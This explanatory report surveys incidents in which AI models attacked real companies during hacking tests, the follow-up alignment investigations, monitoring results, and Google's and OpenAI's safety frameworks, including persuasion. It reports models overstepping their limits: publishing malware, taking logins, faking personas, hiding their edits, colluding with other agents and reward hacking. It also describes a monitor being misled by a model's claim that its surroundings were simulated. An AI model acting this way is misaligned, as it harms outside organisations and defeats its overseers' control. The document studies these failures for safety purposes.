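OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

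At first, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on badly configured tests. By September 9, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. In between, it had revised its view of what the models could have known, though the record of what they did had barely changed.

### What the models did

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts did not specify which systems Claude could attack. Anthropic had switched off its cyber classifiers, as is usual in these tests. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

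| Model | Why it looked beyond the exercise | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | It accidentally made its target unreachable and could not abort the task | Got administrator access to an outside system, collected more logins and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget, the amount of text it could process |
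| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Took logins and user data, and in one run deleted a user's account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It read that an employee of the fictional company regularly tried to install a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name and used a login leaked by a security company to enter its database | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
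| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application | It recognised the company as real and stopped |

Mythos 5 worked hardest to get outside the exercise. It tried to publish its package on PyPI, the public registry most Python software is installed from. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number and tried to use logins for payment services. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It then published the package, which fifteen outside systems installed before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware.

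### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic argued mainly that the prompts had misled the models. Practice networks often contain realistic details, so a realistic target would not by itself show Claude that it had reached the internet. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it had reported on, had stopped by itself. Even in July, though, the company criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone and planned more training on that behaviour.

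On August 31, Anthropic described the incidents as a failure of operational security combined with two alignment issues. Its full assessment in September examined those issues in detail. They are biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even though this could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

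In all four incidents, Claude was still trying to solve the exercise, and Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence or work with other agents. The incidents therefore don't show that the models had plans of their own.

As in the earlier hospital example, the label depends on whether the model had enough information to tell a real target from a simulated one.

### What Mythos 5 could have known

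Anthropic first examined the model's chain of thought. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's protection against bots looked like the real internet, and that uploading a malicious package there would be wrong. It then changed its mind, because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates and took the 2026 date on the systems as a sign that they were staged. After that, it treated almost everything as part of the simulation, including the scanners that installed its package. It never systematically tested whether the systems were real. But a chain of thought can leave things out, and Anthropic's mistake in July had been to rely too heavily on it.

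To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, researchers showed each result it had received to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, which suggests that the model could recognise the signs. During the attack, Mythos 5 had clearly said that a system was real for only about 1% of its actions. The comparison probably exaggerates the bias, however, because the original model had read a prompt saying that everything was simulated and the copies had not. A person who had read that prompt would also have discounted some of the evidence.

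The researchers then paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions could affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it published, it almost never did. When the researchers said that its answer was a private note, the share of answers that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when asked why it was going ahead anyway. These answers are hard to interpret because the wording of a question could change them considerably.

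The strongest evidence comes from tests in which the researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, edited what it had just seen, and let it continue. Another Claude model simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. When the researchers added signs of a real network, Mythos 5 said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs, the same as before. If a sincere belief that the target was simulated had been the main cause of the attack, weakening that belief should have made an attack less likely.

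When the researchers added a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminders about the limits of the task also worked, but only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. These results are limited by the fact that reruns start in the middle of an attack, so the model may partly be continuing what it finds in the transcript.

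Finally, Anthropic used interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity. One of them describes that activity in ordinary language. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. This could mean the model had doubts it did not write down. But the tool's descriptions are sometimes false, and Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

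Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. The reruns seem more useful for deciding between the labels, because they measure what the model does and don't depend on its account of itself. They also compare the same model under different conditions, which matters because AI graders classified most of the results. A grader that is too strict or too lenient distorts a comparison less than it distorts a single percentage.

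Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment, from Google DeepMind, requires only that the model had the information to predict the harm, so Anthropic did not have to establish whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation. The model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack, and Anthropic quoted that passage in July. Under this definition, Anthropic arguably already had enough evidence to call the incident misalignment, but it was using a narrower idea of knowledge, in which a model that says it is in a simulation does not know that it is doing harm.

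### The other models

Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew it was attacking a real company and said so in 89% of its answers to follow-up questions. But in 75% of its answers it also said it had permission, apparently because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the names matched. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

Opus 4.7 therefore needed information about authorisation. In reruns, it interacted with the real site about 69% of the time, and a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interactions only read pages or data. A direct instruction from the operator stopped the interactions. Clear limits in the original prompt might have prevented this incident even with the internet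 connection open.

The research model investigated at length whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model came to the same conclusion 75% of the time. Its decision to stop, which had looked encouraging in July, was much less typical. When Anthropic reran the test from the moment the model recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

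It was much better at stopping if it had an easy way to do so. When the researchers changed its instructions to say that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but the abort command did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured it. Anthropic is less worried about that incident than about the others, although the model never questioned whether it had permission to attack the systems it found. The July label fits that incident better than it fits the other three.

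### Repeating the attack in simulations

Seven runs are too few to show how often a model would behave like this, so Anthropic built simulated exercises in which a model could get the flag only by going outside the permitted systems. An AI auditor ran the scenarios, and the researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as publishing malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

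Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had even lower rates, at 21% and 22%, so Anthropic's models have not become safer on this measure with each generation.

Anthropic gives several reasons for caution about these figures. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably makes the rates higher than they would be in a fixed test. Nobody knows how often customers give models impossible tasks with unclear permission. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that at least part of its environment was fake, and a model that attacks a network it correctly believes to be simulated might leave a real one alone. However, Mythos 5 also said that the real internet was fake, so its claim that a target is fake offers little reassurance.

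The problem also occurs outside hacking exercises. In ordinary coding and data tasks that were impossible to finish without crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross it about 60% of the time, Opus 5 tried 15% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 never tried. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason for the differences between models. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, none of its released models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs.

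### Which safeguards would have stopped the attacks

Anthropic also checked whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had reported in July. The cyber classifiers did best, although Anthropic built them to guard against misuse.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Stop users from hacking with Claude | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
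| Auto-mode classifier, used in Anthropic's coding product | Stop dangerous actions that the user may not have wanted | Would probably have stopped it, denying 66% of actions | Would probably have failed, denying only 7% of actions | Would probably have stopped it, denying 55% of actions |
| New offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards | Detect sabotage and extreme recklessness by a model | Would have missed it, flagging about 1% of actions | Would have detected it, but only because the model wrote about the harm | Would have detected it, flagging about 50% of actions during the attack |

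However, the classifiers did not detect that Claude had left the exercise. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text), probably because the instructions described a hacking challenge. Even when Anthropic had them score only the model's actions, they flagged more than 40% of its turns in each transcript, including many from before it reached the internet. If the classifiers had been on, they would have prevented the intrusion by stopping the test soon after it began.

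Testers and vetted customers who work without these filters need a safeguard that can detect when the model has gone beyond its task. The offline monitor is meant to do roughly this, and its failure on Mythos 5 is the most worrying result in the table. The monitor is an AI model that reads the other model's reasoning and actions. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions instead of 1%. Human hackers in the espionage campaign had got past Claude's refusals with a similar false story about authorised testing, but Mythos 5 produced this one itself and may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

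Hiding the reasoning from the monitor does not work in every case. The research model's reasoning revealed the attack, and the monitor found nothing suspicious in the actions alone. Checking each transcript both with and without the reasoning might have caught both incidents.

Anthropic has since built another monitor that blocks attempts to escape a sandbox as they happen, and found that it reliably catches these behaviours. So safeguards against misalignment can work, although Anthropic built this one after learning what to look for. It is also the only one of the four that could both stop an attack and stay on during a hacking test. The auto-mode classifier blocks too much, so Anthropic does not use it in those tests either.

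### What the tests before release missed

Before its release, Mythos 5 went through hacking tests and alignment tests. The hacking tests ran for many hours in realistic networks and measured what the model could do. The alignment tests looked for bad behaviour, but they had never included the conditions in which the intrusions happened: a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting signs about whether the systems were real. The hacking tests were producing examples of the behaviour, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from outside evaluations, after the runs had finished.

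Anthropic had received one faint warning when it compared two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and was rewarded only if it accepted failure and didn't try to get around the obstacle. The other, trained without these tasks, did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version, which employees had found much more useful. It also had weak evidence that the impossible tasks made the model lazy.

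Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. In a later experiment, the company gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 more alignment training. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), while the released model scored about 4.1. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

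Anthropic now includes the simulated exercises in its pre-release tests, and is adding runs of thousands of turns, more impossible tasks and groups of agents. It still expects to miss some failures, because it cannot simulate every situation and models may behave better when they recognise a test.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the testers had opened the connection on purpose, so an open connection could not fully explain what happened. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge in late July 2026. In ten of them, models acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI identified, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

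In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents, which later agents found and used. Anthropic had not seen concealment or coordination in its own four incidents. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and shut down all the runs within an hour.

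AISI attributed the behaviour to the models' persistence, a very hard task, the lack of any instruction not to contact people online, and the lack of live monitoring. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to treat the challenge as unsolvable by permitted means. But AISI noted that models sometimes overstepped even with the correct instructions, so the faulty prompt cannot be the only cause.

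In October, AISI (2026) followed this by investigating how alignment failures had contributed. During long runs, a model periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four of them, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every simulated run. Even after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

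Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, perhaps partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. A propensity test that relies only on asking a model what it would do could therefore miss the problem.

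Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says the test is simulated. They note that some models also say this during real use. This standard is stricter than the one Anthropic applied to its own simulated exercises, and probably better for deciding on safeguards, because Mythos 5 has already mistaken the real internet for a simulation.

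Results also depend heavily on the scenario. OpenAI reported that Astra never attacked the bait systems in the company's own test, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

### Meta's incident and METR's investigation

In a similar incident, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a company and changed its internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) reported that Meta attributed this to a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access. Irregular said it was the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed, and not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Neither statement explains why the model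 attacked a company once it was online.

METR is independently investigating Anthropic's four incidents. Under an agreement initially lasting eight weeks, METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with it. AISI has also given METR transcripts of its own incident to review. METR does not appear to have published findings on Anthropic's incidents or AISI's by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is about a different document and relies only on that document.

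## Google's framework: cyber-offence under misuse, human control under misalignment

Irregular's faulty tests also let Google's Gemini models onto the internet, where they broke into three companies in May 2026. Google DeepMind had published version 3.1 of its safety rules, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), on April 17, and this still appears to be the latest version as of early December. Google separates misuse from misalignment more sharply than OpenAI does, putting hacking entirely under misuse and the danger that people lose control of a model under misalignment.

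### Thresholds for helping attackers and for escaping control

Google defines misuse risk as the risk that "threat actors" use a deployed or stolen model to cause harm. The misuse part of the framework covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, Google's term for large-scale harm from models that are very good at changing people's beliefs and behaviour. The other part covers machine-learning research and misalignment, where Google is concerned that a model could reduce society's ability to manage AI, for instance by speeding up AI research or undermining human control.

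Both parts of the framework use capability thresholds. A Critical Capability Level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main routes Google foresees. A Tracked Capability Level, which Google introduced in version 3.1, is lower and marks a risk of significant but not severe harm.

Under Google's framework, a model reaches the critical level for cyber if the help it gives people with high-impact attacks adds expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, the company's analysis focuses on how far a model could reduce the cost of such attacks, which measures how useful the model is to an attacker. Google describes the cyber risk as models "assisting" with an attack, so an attack that a model starts by itself is hard to classify. OpenAI's legal framework similarly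 describes models that enable an attack.

For human control, Google has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it can find and use details of its own deployment, and get around basic oversight, well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google also has two critical levels for ML research. A model reaches the first when people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. The first is unusual because it depends on what people have already done with the model, not just on what the model can do.

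The misalignment rules are fairly new. In the previous version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, the misalignment levels were only illustrative, and Google had no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

### The two parts compared

| | Misuse | ML research and misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked levels | CBRN only | Stealth and situational awareness |
| Critical levels | CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation | ML research |
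| Where Google requires deployment safeguards | External deployment | External deployment and high-risk internal deployment |
| Example safeguards | Safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification, fixing jailbreaks and rewards for reporting flaws | Limits on what the model can reach, monitoring with escalation to staff, auditing and alignment training, plus measures against large-scale misuse |
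| Evidence about behaviour | How often people try to misuse models at this level | The model's own propensities, along with past incidents |
| Whether other companies' public models count | Yes | Not listed |
| Recommended security for the model's weights | Level 2+ at every critical level | Level 3 or 4 at the critical levels, and whatever Google judges adequate at the tracked level |

The safeguards for misuse and misalignment differ much as they do in Shah and colleagues' paper, and Google refers readers to separate chapters of that paper for the two lists. The misalignment list also includes measures against misuse, but the misuse list has nothing specifically for a misaligned model. A model that reaches one of the research levels should therefore get both kinds of protection, while a model that reaches only the cyber level might get only protection against misuse.

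The rows on evidence explain more of the difference. For misuse, Google considers what people are likely to do. It can accept weaker safeguards if people rarely attempt a certain kind of attack with AI, or if a rival's public model is just as capable and less well protected, because a thief would then gain little from Gemini. Google sensibly omits this second factor from the misalignment list, since a rival's unsafe model does not make Gemini any safer.

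Google's framework mentions a model's own propensities only in the misalignment part. If Gemini reached the cyber level and attacked machines outside its task in one out of ten test sessions, nothing on the misuse list would make that a reason to delay its release. Google could still take the attacks into account, because the list consists of examples, but its commitment to consider propensities covers only models that reach a misalignment threshold.

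At the tracked level for stealth, Google may accept the risk without further safeguards if good evidence leads it to judge the model "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make significant harm a real possibility. That judgement depends heavily on tests, which can miss problems. Anthropic's alignment tests for Mythos 5 missed the conditions in which the model later attacked real systems. Google does not offer this alternative to further safeguards at the critical levels for ML research, where it also requires a safety case.

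The split between misuse and misalignment matters least for the security of model weights. Google notes that the same controls help against both thieves and a model that tries to copy itself out. The security levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND, and Google's level 2+ adds protection against disloyal employees and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state.

### A strong hacker that never leaves the company

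If Google trained a model that reached the critical level for cyber and used it only internally, it would have to secure the weights. The cyber level would not require deployment safeguards, because Google requires those for misuse "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Google promises a full capability assessment before a model's first external deployment. It may test earlier, but it does not promise a full assessment before employees start using the model.

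Google explains the difference by saying that misuse and ML research can lead to severe harm through different kinds of deployment. It concludes that background checks and limits on access are enough for now to prevent employees from misusing a model. This is reasonable for human employees, because Google knows who they are and can take away their access, and a criminal would usually find it easier to sign up as a customer than to get a job there. A filter against hacking would also get in the way of Google's own security engineers.

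But Google learns nothing about the model from a background check on the engineer. If an honest employee asked the model to test one machine and it attacked another, the controls on employees would help little, except where they also limited what the model could reach.

The other part of the framework might cover this case, but only if the model reached the stealth level or one of the research levels and the work was a high-risk internal deployment, meaning a use that could enable severe harm. Google's examples of such deployments are building internal security infrastructure and automating ML research. An ordinary hacking exercise is not obviously either of these.

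The first condition may be easy to meet. Skilled hacking often includes evading detection, as when GPT-5.3-Codex deleted the security alerts that were stopping it, and a model that can do this could probably evade basic oversight too. Google could then identify a model with dangerous hacking abilities through the stealth level. However, a model might be excellent at finding flaws in software without noticing or using the details of its own situation.

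Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires misalignment safeguards for internal use when a model is skilled at hacking, but not when it is capable of AI self-improvement. Google's framework requires them for ML research ability but not for hacking, so each company has left out a trigger that the other thought necessary. OpenAI's concern that a model skilled at hacking might break out of its sandbox applies equally to Gemini. Google's framework covers customers better, because its misalignment safeguards explicitly extend to external deployment.

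### Gemini's intrusions in May 2026

Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the three intrusions happened during a capture-the-flag exercise. Irregular asked Gemini to retrieve information from software belonging to a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Gemini had internet access by accident. In one case, it guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In the other two, it got in with login details it found in a public repository. It stopped once it had identified the companies as real. Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that it had not retrieved any information.

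Google confirmed this on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the company had contacted the affected organisations and worked with its "training partner" on changes to the partner's testing. Irregular said the same security problem had caused the other companies' incidents, and that it had since fixed all known issues. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. If so, each side could have assumed the other was responsible for keeping the model contained.

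TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) complained that Google had kept quiet for months. Irregular says it notified the relevant companies in late July, which would mean Google waited about seven weeks to confirm the intrusions publicly. Anthropic had publicly disclosed its first three incidents by July 30. If Google also first learned of the intrusions in late July, they had gone unnoticed for about two months.

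Google's public explanation was therefore mostly about the test, as Anthropic's had been at first. The model's decision to stop is a good sign, but a weak one, because Anthropic's research model had also stopped when it recognised a real company, yet rarely did so in reruns. Google does not appear to have published similar reruns for Gemini.

Whether this was misalignment or a mistake depends on the evidence available to Gemini before it stopped. A fictional company's name and an exercise that invites hacking would both suggest that attacking the target was allowed. Login details in a public repository might have suggested otherwise, although a realistic practice network could include those too.

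Google's framework barely applies to the Gemini intrusions. Nobody was using Gemini to attack the companies, so the case does not fit Google's definition of misuse. Guessing passwords and reusing leaked logins are basic techniques and no evidence that a model has reached the critical level for cyber. The public accounts do not describe Gemini evading oversight, so the intrusions are little evidence of stealth. A model could do everything Gemini did and stay below all of the framework's thresholds. Google treats the risk from such a model as acceptable because the model should lack the abilities needed for severe harm.

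That is defensible for three break-ins in which the model reportedly took nothing. The same tendency would be a problem in a later model that was much better at hacking. Reaching the cyber level would trigger account moderation and user verification, but Irregular would have passed any such check.

It is unclear what kind of deployment the exercise was. Google counts releases to outside organisations as external deployments, so giving Irregular access to Gemini probably qualifies. But Google can skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible body inside the company accepts the remaining risk. Google needs some exception like this because outside tests help it find out what a model can do. The exception still leaves Google with the same problem OpenAI had with ExploitGym, where the first tests came before anyone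 knew which safeguards the model needed.

In both parts of the framework, Google says that small, private deployments may pose much less risk than large ones. This is usually true of misuse, because fewer users means fewer people who might use the model to commit crimes. But deployment size is a poor guide to the risk that a model will go beyond what it was asked to do, since Gemini got into three companies' systems with only one tester using it.

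### What Google does beyond the text

Google sometimes does more than the framework requires. The framework says that other considerations may lead to stricter safeguards than those it describes, and Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies safeguards before models reach critical levels. For example, according to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, both that model and Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber, an early warning that Google sets somewhat below the critical level. Neither had reached the critical level, but Google was already using safeguards against cyber misuse.

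Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon, which it withheld from the public on September 30, 2026 (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It first gave the model to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). Like OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for vetted customers, restricting access protects against malicious users but not against a model that oversteps.

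Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the framework's split. It assesses cybersecurity under misuse, and tests whether the safeguards cover hacking requests and withstand jailbreaks. A separate part on loss of control includes the stealth and research levels and an alignment assessment, which looks for cheating and overreach. Google therefore examined the propensities of the same model whose hacking ability it had assessed under misuse. A section on AI control covers monitoring the model and preventing harmful actions. Someone who had read only the cyber part of the framework would not have expected the alignment assessment or the section on control.

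Argon nonetheless overstepped in an outside test. In November, IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026) reported that Argon agents had tried to get into the real website of the research group Epoch AI without authorisation, after the safety company Trajectory Labs gave them an impossible task and told them never to give up. Customers may rarely give such instructions, but an agent that takes an instruction to persist as permission for unauthorised actions is dangerous even when its user is honest.

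The framework leaves Google a lot of room for judgement. Google can accept security below the recommended level if it matches what other companies use for similar models, and the company acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomed the tracked levels and stronger security but criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. So far, the best evidence that Google looks for misalignment in the models that are best at hacking is its report on Argon, and the cyber level does not require it to do the same for the next model.

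## Persuasion: removed from one framework, added to another as misuse

Google's framework puts persuasion under misuse, calling it harmful manipulation. OpenAI began tracking persuasion in 2023, dropped it in 2025 and brought back a version of it in 2026. Both companies describe the danger mainly as a person using a model to change other people's minds. But a model can also do this without a malicious user, for instance by flattering people or talking the researchers who oversee it into relaxing its limits.

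### OpenAI's persuasion levels

OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, along with cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, and OpenAI was concerned that a model could produce it at almost no cost. It therefore rated models by the kind of human persuasion they could match.

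| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI feared |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade as well as a low-quality article | Almost nothing, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | Persuade as well as a typical opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person | Help for scams, biased journalism and political campaigns |
| High | Persuade as well as someone able to change opinion across a whole country | Large effects on elections |
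| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower with safeguards in place. It also had to stop developing any model that remained Critical despite its safeguards.

Most of the feared harms involved people such as scammers and campaigners, but the levels measured what a model could do, regardless of who wanted it done. The category also included OpenAI's tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). A misaligned model could use the same skills to get past its overseers, so OpenAI could have treated a high rating as a warning of both misuse and misalignment risks.

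### Why OpenAI dropped the category

In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its Model Spec, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations (organised attempts to sway public opinion). Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing models for persuasion risks before release.

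OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the category did not fit the framework's criteria for severe harm. It also said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work with lawmakers and C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording where digital content came from.

A safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that the change was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and harder to define than hacking or weapons. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said it ignored context, because persuasion may be especially dangerous to children and to people in authoritarian states. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now be leaving persuasion to society and regulators,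 or to its own usage rules, and said it was unclear how this would work in politics.

In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the objection that matters most for misalignment. He could find only one criterion that might exclude persuasion, which requires the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. People can in principle correct a false belief, but they may not want to once they hold it. A model at the old Critical level could presumably also convince people, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was not Critical.

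OpenAI's position is easier to defend for ordinary political persuasion. The framework measures severe harm in deaths, grave injuries and money, and damage to a democracy is hard to express in any of these. The position is much weaker for a model that persuades its overseers. If a model talks a researcher into giving it internet access, correcting the researcher's belief a week later will not undo whatever the model did in the meantime.

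Version 2 of the framework still covers part of this danger. One of its research categories, undermining safeguards, includes both a model's ability and its propensity to weaken safeguards, for example by deceiving people or colluding with the models that monitor it. Persuading an overseer to drop a safeguard would probably count. If the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI suggests requiring evidence that its safeguards would still work. But without a persuasion category, the framework no longer gives OpenAI a clear reason to measure how persuasive a model is.

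### Manipulation returns to the frameworks

Google added persuasion to its framework as a misuse risk in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed it from its own. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the new version described models with powerful manipulative abilities that "could be misused" to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google's account of its research on the subject, King (2026) calls the new capability level exploratory and says it concerns direct interactions between people and AI.

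Google DeepMind kept persuasion classified as a misuse risk in April 2026, so it requires deployment safeguards only for external release, as it does for hacking. But Google's own researchers work with a model before release and are the people best placed to loosen its restrictions. Google might still detect a model that could persuade them to do so under its tracked level for stealth, if it counts persuading an overseer as getting around oversight.

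OpenAI brought back harmful manipulation as a risk in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, probably because the EU code lists it. The framework's definition could include a model acting by itself, but all its examples are campaigns that people would run. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from the framework's other three risks, but says it is still early in developing an approach to this one. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better remedy than testing beforehand.

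Monitoring after release makes sense for influence operations. A persuasive message about immigration can look the same whether it comes from a charity or a foreign intelligence service, and investigators may recognise an operation only when they see many accounts working together. But this monitoring starts too late to stop a model from persuading its developers to release it.

OpenAI could treat that case as loss of control, a category where the framework sometimes covers internal use. But the loss-of-control tiers describe autonomy, deception and the ability to avoid detection. A model that openly argues for more freedom using only true statements may not have deceived anyone or hidden anything.

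### How persuasive models are

In text conversations, AI is now more persuasive than the expert humans who have competed against it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for how well they did relative to the AI.

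Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

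The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

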